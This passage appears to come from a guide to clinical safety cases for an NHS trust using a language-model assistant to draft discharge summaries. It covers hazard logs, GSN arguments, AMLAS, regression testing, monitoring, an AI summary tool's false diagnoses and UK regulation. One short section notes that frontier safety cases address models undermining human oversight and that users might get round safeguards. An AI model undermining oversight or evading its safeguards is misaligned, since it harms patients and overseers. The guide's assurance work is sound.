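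The team also has to look for doubts that could defeat the argument. Suppose a pharmacist plants 100 errors in test drafts, doctors correct 80 of them, and the team claims from this that doctors correct most harmful errors. Someone might doubt the claim because GPs keep reporting mistakes, or doubt the evidence because the pharmacist counted any edit as a correction. Someone else might accept the result but point out that doctors read drafts more slowly in the test than on the ward. Teams easily miss this last doubt because it doesn't dispute the test result. The team should write down each doubt with its answer, or state that it has no answer.

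Many safety engineers draw arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram is a tree with the top claim, or goal, in a rectangle. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is how the team divides the claim, such as "argue over each hazard in the log". Smaller claims follow in their own rectangles, and the branches end in circles that name the evidence. Boxes with rounded ends hold context, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". A small diamond under a claim means the team has not yet supported it.

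The two NHS standards imply an argument of this kind without setting it out. Habli, White and colleagues (2018) drew it in GSN in *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* Their top claim is that the system is safe to use in a defined care setting, supported by the claim that the organisation manages and accepts the remaining risk from every identified hazard. A risk is acceptable if it meets the criteria in the risk matrix, or if the clinical benefits outweigh it and nobody can practicably reduce it further. The evidence at the bottom of the diagram is the hazard log, so the argument fails if the log leaves out a serious hazard or scores one wrongly. A trust using a language model cannot be confident that its log avoids either error.

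### What NHS safety case reports contain

NHS England expects an argument, but published reports are mostly organised around the hazard log. Concentric's report on its consent system covers the scope and intended use, the software's components, its device status, the safety team and its method, 15 hazards, the safety officer's duties and the handling of incidents. Near the end, under the heading "Safety claims", the company claims that it knows all foreseeable hazards and that they are at an acceptable or tolerable level. It also claims to have robust arrangements for monitoring the product in use. Other parts of the report support both claims to some extent, but readers have to work out which parts.

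Other documents follow the same pattern. *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which covers a national standard for the content of referrals, has about 13 pages on hazards and one page for a summary safety statement, followed by a table of compliance with DCB0129. NHS Scotland's report template has 34 numbered headings. They include assumptions and reasonably foreseeable misuse, both useful for a chat assistant, but none is for explaining how the evidence supports the conclusion.

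There is no reliable figure for how often reports lack an explicit argument. Habli and colleagues reviewed 20 reports that NHS Digital's safety team chose as representative of those it had assessed over five years, and held workshops with 34 clinicians, engineers and assessors. They describe the argument as "often implicit" but do not count the reports without an explicit one. Most of the reports did not describe the system and its clinical setting in detail, and writers rarely justified accepting a remaining risk except by citing its place in the risk matrix. The study is old, but its sample may have been better than other reports of its time. According to Sujan and Habli, the NHS enforced the standards only for systems that connect directly to national infrastructure. Reports that nobody had to submit were probably no better than those in the sample. In *A Method of Justifying Confidence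 in the Safety of Digital Health Interventions*, Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis also say that safety claims about digital health products are often vague.

### The argument for drafting discharge summaries

The trust's evidence in this example is invented. Since approval on 7 September, the trust's reviewers have compared 600 drafts with the patients' notes and found three harmful errors. The measured rate is 0.5%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. The top claim is the earlier one about discharge summaries, and seven smaller claims support it.

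| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has described the task, users and setting accurately | The template, ward visits and sampled conversations | Strong |
| 2. The log covers the hazards of drafting | Workshop records; guide words and a control diagram for the medicines list; the PRSB's hazards for discharge summaries and outpatient letters | Strong for medicines, borrowed for the rest |
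| 3. At most 1.5% of drafts contain a harmful error | Three errors in 600 drafts | Strong for the version tested |
| 4. The software blocks a signature until the doctor has marked each blood thinner, and rejects allergies that are not in the record | The seller's tests, which the trust repeated with dummy patients | Strong |
| 5. Doctors correct most of the harmful errors that remain | The Kenyan studies of clinicians using a model's advice | Borrowed from a different task; local evidence missing |
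| 6. The model in service is the one the trust tested | The seller's word | Borrowed |
| 7. The remaining risk meets the trust's criteria | Ratings in the log; a reason for not yet linking the assistant to the prescribing system | Strong for the false allergy (H-02), missing for the omitted blood thinner change (H-01) |

Claim 5 is the weakest claim and the one the argument depends on most. The doctor's check is a single claim in the argument, but the hazard log lists it as a separate control in each entry, so a reader might think the trust has many controls. If doctors sign drafts without reading them, every hazard that relies on the check becomes more likely at once.

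At the upper limit in claim 3, 30 of the 2,000 weekly drafts would contain a harmful error, and the number of faulty letters would depend on how many of these errors the doctors catch. More tests of the model would narrow the range in claim 3 but provide no evidence for claim 5, so the trust should test whether its doctors catch planted errors before it reads another 600 drafts.

The trust could also change the argument so that fewer hazards depend on claim 5. If the prescribing system filled in the medicines section, claim 4 would cover most medicine errors. Ordinary code gives the same output for the same input, so a few hundred tests of the link would give much stronger evidence than a few hundred tests of the model. Currently, claim 4 covers less than it seems to, because the software can require a doctor to mark a blood thinner as "continued" or "stopped" but cannot ensure that the answer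 is correct.

### Three layers and their owners

The manufacturer's report and the hospital's own report form two layers of a safety case. A product built on another company's model has a third layer underneath, and the standards do not make anyone responsible for it.

| Layer | Owner | What the owner must promise the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base-model supplier | Which version is running; notice before it changes or disappears; known failures, with test results and conditions; prompt news of faults that other customers find |
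| Product or configuration | The seller, or the trust for any template that adds a function | The intended use; the rate of harmful errors in that use, with the model version and test method; proof that the software's limits work; new tests after each model change; a list of controls for the trust to carry out |
| Site | The trust | To its executives, who accept the risk: staff keep to the approved uses and their conditions; the doctors' check works at a measured rate; someone looks for other uses and can stop them |

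A promise is useful if the owner of the next layer can rely on it without repeating the work. A version name, for example, does not help if the supplier changes the model but keeps the name. Each owner can claim only what the layer below supports and what their own testing establishes.

If the base-model supplier promises nothing, the seller has to treat the model as a component that might do anything and build software around it to contain the damage, as aviation engineers already do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI component that stabilises a drone in flight, with a separate monitor that stops commands for unexpectedly large changes of direction from reaching the propellers. The monitor reduces how much engineers have to prove about the AI itself. Habli and colleagues add that a monitor is much harder to build when there is no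 correct answer to compare the output with.

The trust can do without the supplier's promises for uses where software can check the model's output. Software can compare a list of medicines with the drug chart and an allergy with the patient's record, but it has no such check for a paragraph about why the patient was confused on admission, or for advice on when to restart a drug. For those, the trust depends on the model's measured error rate and the doctor's check, and the measured rate goes out of date if the supplier changes the model without notice.

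The seller can partly make up for the lack of notice by running the same past cases through the model at regular intervals and comparing the answers. The seller should tell the trust that claim 6 is an assumption. If the supplier's terms forbid clinical use, the supplier could also withdraw the service, and the trust would need a plan for writing 2,000 letters a week without it. If the seller makes no promises either, the trust has only its own tests to rely on and should keep to tasks whose output staff can check against a source.

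### System cards and benchmarks as evidence

A base-model supplier publishes most of its safety information about a model in a system card, which describes the tests the supplier ran and the weaknesses it found. A system card can show that the supplier tested a named version, and it can supply causes for the hazard log, such as a tendency to agree with users. It cannot give the rate at which the model leaves out blood thinners when it works from the trust's template and notes. The supplier also writes the card itself, and the card often covers dangers other than clinical ones. Habli and colleagues give the example of the British and American AI safety institutes' tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release. These covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. A trust could learn from them that a determined user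 might get round the safeguards, but not how accurately the model copies a list of medicines.

Health benchmarks are closer to the trust's task, but an average score can hide serious failures. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, the errors with serious consequences came from a small subset of the questions, so the same models could look much safer on a benchmark with a different mix of questions.

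A study's result also depends on how it marks the answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompting method on public cases, and the size of the safety gain depended on who or what judged the answers. The study measured whether a response earned a "safe" label, not what happened to patients. Its researchers state that any claim about deployment would first need a prospective evaluation with clinicians. In the trust's argument, a benchmark gives a little support to claim 3 and none to claim 5.

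Evidence from a product maker's simulations needs similar care. TORTUS, an ambient scribe, has a filter that removes unsupported statements from its notes. The company tested it in the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme in which makers of AI devices explore regulatory problems, and wrote up the results for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The filter cut the share of passages that strayed beyond the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. These are reductions of 86% and 55%, so a safety case based on the simulation would overstate the filter's effect in use. Such a filter also cannot restore information missing from the draft.

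### AMLAS and the BIG argument

Two methods from the University of York give teams a ready-made structure for arguments about AI. The older is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each with a pattern for its part of the argument. The developer sets the scope, turns the whole system's safety requirements into requirements for the machine-learning component, and then justifies the data, training, tests and installation. The finished argument supports the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment.

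Habli and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. The system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated the same cases. To meet a requirement based on this hazard, the developers added the change in dose to the system's inputs and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8%.

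The developers could do this because the system had only one use. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), which adapts AMLAS for the NHS, advises makers to define the intended use and its limits at the start, so that nobody extends the system's functions in unsafe ways. It also asks makers and adopters to agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes. The safety case that Sujan and colleagues planned for the software that listens for cardiac arrests also relies on a fixed use. They would analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the AI and its screen, and test the result in a simulated call centre. This method would not help them much if call handlers could also ask the software about poisons.

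The seller could apply AMLAS to the trust's assistant one use at a time. For drafting summaries, the stages on scope, requirements, tests and installation would work, but those on data and training would not, because the base-model supplier handled both without a particular use in mind and may not describe what it did.

The BIG argument is meant to cover general-purpose models as well. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the argument weighs safety against other ethical aims, joins the technical and social sides, and builds on established safety practice. It has four linked parts, which would apply to the trust as follows:

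- An ethics argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. The doctors save time, while patients and GPs live with the errors, so the trust would have to show that patients gain something too, such as letters that reach their GP sooner.
- A system argument covers the assistant together with the doctors, the wards and the surrounding software.
- A purpose-specific argument covers the set-up for drafting summaries. Habli and colleagues would also put document search here if a product uses it to make a general model more accurate at one task.
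- A general-purpose argument covers the base model's capabilities and safeguards.

This matches the three layers fairly well and gives the missing bottom layer a place in the case. But the system argument still begins with a defined operating context and a list of hazardous scenarios. Habli and colleagues say the team needs a further argument for why it is confident that the list is complete. The trust could use its register in that argument, along with its estimate of unseen uses.

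The BIG argument goes further than AMLAS by requiring the system to stay safe outside its defined context. For a self-steering ferry, that might mean slowing down in fog, which sensors can detect. When a doctor moves from a discharge summary to a question about a dose, the assistant receives only more text, with no separate sensor reading to mark the change. A team could use this requirement to show that it finds and stops uses outside the defined context, but Habli and colleagues do not show how. They present the BIG argument as a template and say case studies are urgently needed.

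### Safety cases for frontier models

Companies that train the most capable models have also begun to publish safety cases, or sketches of them. According to Habli and colleagues, this work deals almost exclusively with large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or undermining human oversight. The writer usually argues that the model cannot cause the harm, or that controls would prevent it.

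This kind of argument does not work for clinical error. A weak model easily passes a company's weapons assessment, which asks what the model could do for a malicious user. But a hospital worries that the model will do an ordinary task badly for a well-meaning doctor, and in that case a weak model may be the most dangerous choice. Even an excellent safety case about biological weapons from the base-model supplier would give the trust no evidence for any of its seven claims.

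### One case for the platform or one for each use

Medical schools teach junior doctors knowledge and professional values, examiners test a sample of both, and senior doctors supervise. Nobody approves a doctor separately for every question a patient might ask. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes that society assure health language models in a similar way. Developers would state the values of clinical practice explicitly and train the model to hold to them, and oversight after release would cover drift and slow harms such as dependency. A regulator would then ask whether there is a principled reason to trust the model, much as doctors ask whether a treatment has a plausible biological mechanism. If this worked, one case could cover uses that nobody had listed, whereas case-by-case assessment does not help a patient whose doctor relies on such a use.

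A platform-wide case could also draw on statistics, because the trust can sample its staff's conversations without a list of uses. If clinicians read 3,000 conversations chosen at random and found none that could have harmed a patient, the rule of three would put the overall rate of such conversations below 0.1%. Testing every use separately would take much more reading. Some evidence for one use also applies to others. In the Airlock, the maker of Octopath, which finds dividing cells in images of tumours, reported similar accuracy in breast, neuroendocrine and skin cancers. It proposed to reuse its technical evidence for each new tissue and repeat only the clinical part.

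Several differences weaken the comparison with a junior doctor. A doctor works within a specialty, calls a senior colleague when unsure, and can lose the right to practise. The hospital can also check a doctor's training but cannot inspect a model's. Two of the three safeguards that Williams and colleagues propose would therefore depend on the base-model supplier, which may make no commitments.

A low average rate of harm can also hide serious risks. At 10,000 conversations a week, a harm rate of 0.1% still means ten harmful conversations. A rare and dangerous use barely affects the average, and a sample of 3,000 might include only three questions about children's doses. At the MHRA's workshop on Octopath, representatives of the bodies that certify devices said that current rules typically require new clinical tests for each type of tissue, though participants had little time and some wanted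 to return to the question. Still, if specialists hesitate to apply results from one tissue to another in a program with a single function, a hospital has little reason to apply results from discharge summaries to drug doses.

The alternative is a safety case for each bounded use, plus an argument that the trust finds and stops any other uses. This limits the trust to claims it can test, and it agrees with Habli and colleagues, who want developers to check general capabilities in advance and assess safety risk once the context is settled. Its weakness is that the claim about finding other uses covers the whole platform, so this approach still needs an argument about the platform.

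They can at least put numbers on that claim. Suppose the trust samples 1,000 conversations a month, and staff begin to use the assistant for a task that makes up one conversation in 1,000. The trust can be 95% confident of finding this use within about three months, by which time staff will have relied on it about 130 times. That many uses may be tolerable if staff are rewording leaflets, but not if they are asking about children's doses.

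Preventing unintended use is also difficult. In the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates thought disclaimers were insufficient and wanted makers to build in technical limits. They also recognised that strict limits could make a product less attractive than general-purpose tools without them, such as those on doctors' phones.

For clinical uses, bounded cases are better supported at present, because a trust can tie each claim to a test of that use. The trust still needs the short platform case, which should include the search for new uses. It can speed up that search for the hazards it fears most. For example, software could check every conversation for a drug name together with a child's age, and would probably find questions about children's doses within days. It would miss dangerous uses that nobody had thought to look for, so the monthly sample would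 have to continue.

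## Approving, monitoring and changing a deployed model

The trust's safety argument holds for one model version, one prompt template and one group of wards. Before the assistant is released, someone has to decide that the argument is strong enough to justify using it with patients. After release, the trust has to notice if the argument no longer holds, which can happen even if nobody at the hospital changes anything.

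### Going live under DCB0160

The manufacturer gives the trust its safety case report, its hazard log and a list of the controls transferred to the trust. For a language model, the trust should also ask exactly which version the manufacturer tested, when the base-model supplier plans to retire it, and which features the manufacturer could switch on later. The trust then assesses what the manufacturer could not, mainly the trust's own notes, template, staff and links to other systems.

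DCB0160 requires the trust to formally review the system before deployment and record the result in its own safety case report. The CSO approves the report, and an executive accepts the residual risk. In the invented trust, the release on 7 September should have failed this review on H-01, the omitted change to a blood thinner, because nobody had justified going live without the link to the prescribing system.

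The executive could still have approved the release on conditions, such as a limit of two wards at first, a deadline for the link and an end date for the approval. An end date makes the people who want the assistant justify keeping it, whereas an open-ended approval continues until somebody takes the unpopular decision to stop it.

After release, each entry in the trust's safety incident log should include the model version, the template version and the hazard number. The trust should also save the draft with the signed letter, because nobody can recreate the draft later.

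The CSO then has to judge whether an incident undermines the safety case. The estimate in H-01 is about one serious bleed every ten years with the new controls in place. If one bleed occurred in the first year, the CSO could not tell whether it was bad luck or a sign that the estimate was too low. Two bleeds in that year would have a chance of about 0.5% if the estimate were right, so the trust should conclude that the estimate is wrong.

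### Changes behind the same product name

The seller of a chat assistant can switch the product to a different model overnight without publishing a release note. The seller can also change the product's hidden instructions or filters, which may alter the drafts it produces just as much. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) warns that the behaviour of systems built on language models can shift significantly without explicit design changes.

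New features can introduce clinical uses that nobody has assessed. For example, if the seller adds image upload to an assistant that drafts discharge summaries, a doctor could immediately photograph an ECG and ask what it shows. Testing the summaries would not reveal this diagnostic use, because the assistant would still draft them as well as before. The contract should therefore require the seller to deliver new features switched off.

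The trust can rerun past cases itself instead of relying on the seller. Each night, software could send the assistant the notes of 30 past patients and compare the medicines in each draft with a list that pharmacists have already checked. If the model had started to shorten medicine lists, the trust would find out before doctors signed the next day's letters, but the check would not detect a small rise in a rare error.

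### What should trigger a review

The invented trust reviews the assistant whenever one of four things happens:

| Trigger | Example | What the trust does first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or template | The seller moves to the base model's successor | Runs the regression test set and rechecks every rating that relied on the old version |
| New tool access | The assistant can search the web, read images or write to the patient record | Keeps the feature off until a hazard workshop has covered it |
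| New user group | Physiotherapists or agency doctors get accounts | Confirms that the new users can carry out the checks in the log, and trains them |
| New use in the register | A sample of conversations shows staff summarising overnight notes | Decides whether staff may continue while it assesses the use |

Only the first trigger calls mainly for a regression test, which repeats old tests to see whether an update has made anything worse. The trust's test set has 500 past admissions, 150 of which include a change to a blood thinner. For each admission, clinicians have listed the facts that a good summary must contain. A reviewer using this list needs perhaps three minutes per draft, so checking a new version takes about 25 hours. Reviewers should not know which version produced a draft.

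Blood thinner changes are far more common in the 500 test cases than in ordinary work. The trust can therefore use the results to compare two versions, but not to estimate the error rate on the wards. It should use the same cases for every version and put new ones, such as those added after an incident, in a separate set. It should also keep the cases from the seller, who could otherwise adjust a template until it passes them without improving anything else.

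The trust fixes its limits before it sees any results. It holds an update if any of these is true:

- The software accepts even one allergy that is not in the patient's record.
- The new version omits eight or more of the 150 blood thinner changes. At the current omission rate of 2%, the expected number is three, and chance alone would produce eight or more about 1% of the time.
- The number of errors likely to get past the signing doctors rises by more than a fifth.

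The second limit would catch a serious fault but usually miss a modest one. If the omission rate doubled to 4%, the test would hold the update only about one time in four. A lower limit would catch more faults, but it would also hold many harmless updates. The trust can estimate how much chance variation the third limit should allow by running the old version twice on the same cases and measuring how much the two runs differ.

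The MHRA also found that statistical significance does not always mean clinical importance, and wants thresholds to be based on clinically meaningful outcomes. An update should be held if the software misses even one allergy, but not because of a statistically significant rise in clumsy sentences.

### Fewer fabrications, more omissions

Suppose the seller announces a new version that fabricates less. Reducing fabrications often increases omissions, because a model that includes only high-confidence statements is more likely to leave something out. The trust runs its test on the new version, using the hypothetical catch rates from the earlier example, in which doctors correct 95% of fabrications but only 30% of omissions.

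| Errors in 500 test drafts | Old version | New version | New version with a revised template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| Omissions | 40 | 55 | 42 |
| All errors | 70 | 65 | 56 |
| Fabrications that doctors would miss | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Omissions that doctors would miss | 28 | 38.5 | 29.4 |
| All errors that doctors would miss | 29.5 | 39 | 30.1 |

The new version makes fewer errors in total, and the seller could truthfully advertise that it cuts fabrications by two-thirds. But about a third more errors would reach GPs, so the trust holds back the update.

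The rise from 40 omissions to 55 could be due to chance. Because both versions drafted the same cases, the trust can compare them using only the cases where one version had an omission and the other did not. Suppose only the old version had an omission in 10 cases and only the new version in 25. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 500 patients, the figure would be about 11%, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

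The seller then revises the template so that the assistant must account for every medicine on the chart. Omissions fall to 42, and the errors likely to get past doctors rise by only 2% compared with the old version. The trust approves this combination for two wards, and then for the rest. The owners of every hazard log entry that lists omission as a cause check their ratings and record the new version.

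The base-model supplier may retire the old version before the trust has finished testing the new one. If so, the trust should stop using the assistant until it has the results. A less disruptive fallback is for doctors to write the medicines section by hand while the assistant drafts the rest.

### What to check each month

| Measure | How the trust collects it | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|
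| Errors in drafts and in signed letters | Clinicians compare 200 drafts, and the letters that doctors signed, with the notes | More harmful errors than the log assumes |
| Edits and time to signature | Software logs for every draft | The weekly share of edited drafts moves by five points |
| New types of use | A random sample of conversations | Any new use that gives advice or takes action |
| Incidents and near misses | Incident forms, queries from GPs and a button on the signing screen | One faulty letter that harms a patient, or several with the same fault |

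Checking the signed letter as well as the draft is worthwhile because it measures how often doctors catch errors in real work. If the 200 drafts contain 28 errors and the doctors correct 14, the catch rate is 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, but three months of samples would narrow that range. This method also doesn't require a pharmacist to plant mistakes in real letters.

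Edit rates are quick and easy to collect, but ambiguous. If doctors edit fewer drafts, the assistant may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading. Checking a sample of drafts for errors helps distinguish the two, because the share with errors falls if the assistant has improved and stays the same if doctors have stopped reading. The edit rate is more useful for detecting sudden changes. If doctors normally change 60% of 2,000 weekly drafts, chance moves the figure by about two points, so a sudden drop to 50% has some other cause, perhaps a new model or a new intake of junior doctors.

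The trust could pause only part of the assistant's use by holding back a version, withdrawing one section of the letter, or suspending use on a single ward. A CSO will be more willing to do this than to go back to having doctors write every letter.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the National Commission on AI regulation, doubts that rules alone will be enough. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), she said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI. Checking the sample of 200 letters alone takes 33 hours a month.

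### A false diagnosis of diabetes in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The two of them looked through his notes and found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents.

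The patient had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time, but the summary did not mention it. Instead, it listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses, all of them false. It attributed the letter to a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". These look like placeholders, so the tool may have written a sample letter because it never received the text of the real one. Nolan does not report a cause, and the company did not answer Nolan's questions.

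An NHS representative, Matthew Noble, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.

In the practice's hazard log, an entry like this one would have covered the incident. Its wording and ratings are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient receives treatment for an illness they do not have, or misses care for one they do have, because the record contains a false summary of a hospital letter |
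| Causes | Fabrication; the letter's text does not reach the tool; the reviewer saves the uncorrected draft |
| Clinical effect | Dangerously low blood sugar from unnecessary diabetes medicines; missed follow-up; distress |
| Existing controls | A member of staff checks each summary before filing it |
| Initial rating | Considerable at medium likelihood, or major at low: 3 |
| Further controls | **Limit:** the software rejects a summary if the hospital or patient does not match the letter; an edit overwrites the draft, so nobody can save the original; a new long-term diagnosis needs a second confirmation. **Sources:** the letter appears beside the summary |
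| Residual rating | Considerable at low likelihood, or major at very low: 2 |
| Owner | The practice's lead for incoming letters |
| Status | Open |

The human check failed even though the reviewer spotted the error. A test that counted the errors reviewers noticed would have recorded this as a success, so the trust should instead count the errors left in what doctors sign.

The incident involved human error, but the system's design also contributed. Interrupting someone who is writing a summary by hand leaves an unfinished record, whereas with Annie the interruption left a complete but false one. An NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that a "human in the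 loop" can become superficial governance, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped.

The invented trust's log lists the GP practice's review of incoming summaries as an existing control for H-02, the false allergy. That check failed in the London incident. The residual rating can stand because the controls that the trust added act before the letter leaves the hospital, but the trust should no longer rely on the practice to catch its mistakes.

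### Where reports go, and why few arrive

If the product is a medical device, staff can submit a Yellow Card report as well as telling the manufacturer, the commissioner and the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. The MHRA uses the Yellow Card scheme, which is also open to patients, to collect reports of suspected problems with medicines and devices. Annie was a class I device, so a Yellow Card report would have been appropriate. The trust's assistant is not a device, and the MHRA has no device maker to pursue if it goes wrong.

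Errors in model output rarely reach either reporting system. A doctor who corrects a draft has no reason to think of the error as an incident. If the doctor misses it, a GP in a different organisation may find it weeks later and phone the ward, and the doctor may never hear of it. Once a doctor has signed the letter, the mistake looks like the doctor's own. HSSIB's search of the national records found very few reports that attributed an incident even to electronic prescribing, which hospitals have used for far longer than chat assistants. Staff who used the model for a purpose that the trust had suspended have a further reason not to report errors.

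A low number of reports is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the trust can compare it with its own estimates. The estimates in H-01 imply that, even with the new controls, about 21 letters a year that omit a change to a blood thinner will reach GPs, and that somebody will notice about 16 of them. If the incident log shows only one or two, either the estimate is too high or most of the noticed errors are not being reported. To collect more reports, the trust could ask local practices to send every query about a discharge letter to one address, and add a button to the signing screen so that doctors can quickly flag a bad draft.

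### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and made 44 recommendations in September 2026. These address most of the problems above, although mainly for medical devices.

The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and care providers to set out which risk controls each side will carry out. According to HTN, the aim is that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also proposes a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use an AI product, and a shared repository of good practice for providers that contribute their own methods. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* supports the emphasis on shared responsibility. A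 contract between the manufacturer and the provider would not include the base-model supplier, which can change the model overnight.

Staged authorisation would place a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions at first, and grant it fuller authorisation once evidence from real use showed that it was safe. The first sites would be providers that can show they are ready for AI. That is sensible for patients, but evidence from the best-prepared hospitals may make a product look safer than it will be in hospitals that adopt it later and have nobody to read its drafts.

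The third proposal is to authorise changes in advance, usually through a predetermined change control plan, an idea from the US Food and Drug Administration. The manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those updates without a full reassessment. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports such plans but notes that UK device regulations do not yet formally provide for them. *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, from the health regulators' joint AI and Digital Regulations Service, describes a trial of new approaches to updating a language-model tool. The service advises that each change must keep the device within its intended use and that the manufacturer should compare performance before and after.

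A draft amendment to the device regulations would make the plans official. In *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the government to adopt the amendment in December 2026 and bring it into force in June 2027, if Parliament agrees. An outside certification body would have to approve each plan. Class I devices do not normally have such a body, and it is unclear who would approve their plans.

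The commission also wants makers to report when a product's performance declines. It wants a better Yellow Card scheme, fines for makers that break the rules, and a public search tool for safety information about AI devices.

### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but so far it has mostly set out a timetable. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA will consult in 2027 on how to classify AI devices, and a roadmap with dates and responsibilities for every recommendation will follow by spring 2027. The third phase of the AI Airlock will test ways to monitor devices after release.

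The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices. On 28 October, Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) still described this as a commitment, and there was no sign of the draft by 5 December.

The forthcoming guidance, staged authorisation, advance approval of changes and the proposed monitoring duties are all for AI-enabled medical devices, and the trust's assistant is not one. Two other parts of the programme could still affect the trust. A new definition of a medical device might bring some assistants under device law, and the revised DCB0129 and DCB0160 could require sellers to give notice of model changes even if their products are not devices.

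Until then, the trust can get much of the benefit by contract. It could agree an annex with the seller that works like a change control plan. The seller could move to a new model version if that version passes the trust's test set within agreed limits, and would otherwise need the CSO's approval. This would give the seller a predictable route for routine updates, and the trust would know about each one before its doctors use it.

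## Judging whether a safety case is sound

Board members and buyers usually see a safety case only when it is finished and signed. They can't repeat the tests, and few of them know enough about hazard analysis to notice hazards that a workshop missed. They can still look for signs that the team skipped the work, and an hour with the safety case report and the hazard log should be enough to find most of those signs.

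### Eight checks

| What to check | Sign of failure | What a sound case contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wording from the seller's marketing, such as "supports staff across the care pathway" | The task, users and wards, and the uses the hospital has ruled out |
| Hazards | Names of technical faults, such as "hallucination" or "server failure" | What could happen to a patient |
| Residual risks | "Acceptable" in every row, with no reasons | A reason for accepting each risk, and some risks the team found hard to accept |
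| Controls | "Clinician will review" and nothing else | Limits built into the software, and a measured rate at which clinicians catch errors |
| Version | No model version | The version the team tested and the version now in service |
| Evidence | Only the seller's tests or published studies | Tests on the hospital's own notes, with its own staff |
| Upkeep | No log entries since go-live | Incidents, revised ratings and dates of the latest checks |
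| Safety officer | A signature and no other trace | Workshop records, objections and changes that the CSO asked for |

Most of these failures are older than language models. Participants in workshops held in 2016 described many of them in ordinary hospital software (Habli et al., 2018). They said that defining the scope was often the hardest part of the work, because engineers and clinicians understood terms such as "intended use" differently. Hospitals took hazards from the manufacturer's log because they assumed the manufacturer was more competent. Some teams started with a risk rating and then looked for a severity and a likelihood to match. Teams also relied heavily on training as a control, although participants considered it a weak one. These findings are a decade old, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does today.

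A log in which every final rating is tolerable may be sound, since a hospital should not release a system with unacceptable risks. The reviewer should look at how the team lowered the ratings. If a risk fell by two points because staff attended a training session, the team probably wanted the lower number. A log for discharge summaries ought to start from an existing one, so copied hazards are a fault only when nobody has checked them against local practice, for example if the log mentions a department that the hospital doesn't have.

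"Clinician will review" deserves particular suspicion as a control for a language model, because most of the model's errors are plausible. One clinician at the workshops pointed out that obviously wrong results are easy to spot and that the difficult ones are "wrong but plausible".

The quickest way to test whether the clinical safety officer took part in the work, rather than only signing the report, is to ask them which hazard worried them most and what the team changed because of it. An officer who took part can answer without looking it up in the report.

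### A marked extract

The hospital trust in this example is invented, as is its paperwork. It is a neighbour of the trust in the running example and uses the same assistant to draft 500 discharge summaries a week. A board member reads these lines on 5 December 2026:

1. **Scope:** A secure AI platform that empowers staff to deliver faster, safer care in all settings.
2. **Hazards:** H1, AI hallucination. H2, system downtime.
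3. **Controls:** Clinicians will review all output before use.
4. **Residual risk:** H1, 2. H2, 2. All risks are acceptable.
5. **Evidence:** The supplier's model scores above 90% in medical licensing examinations.
6. **Dates:** Go-live on 2 March 2026. Hazard log last updated on 27 February 2026.
7. **Approval:** The clinical safety officer joined the project on 26 February 2026 and approved this report on 27 February 2026.

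Line 1 would fit almost any software. It also commits the trust to more than it probably intended, because "all settings" includes the children's wards and the labour ward. Neither hazard in line 2 refers to a patient, and line 2 omits the most likely serious error, a summary that leaves out a change to a medicine.

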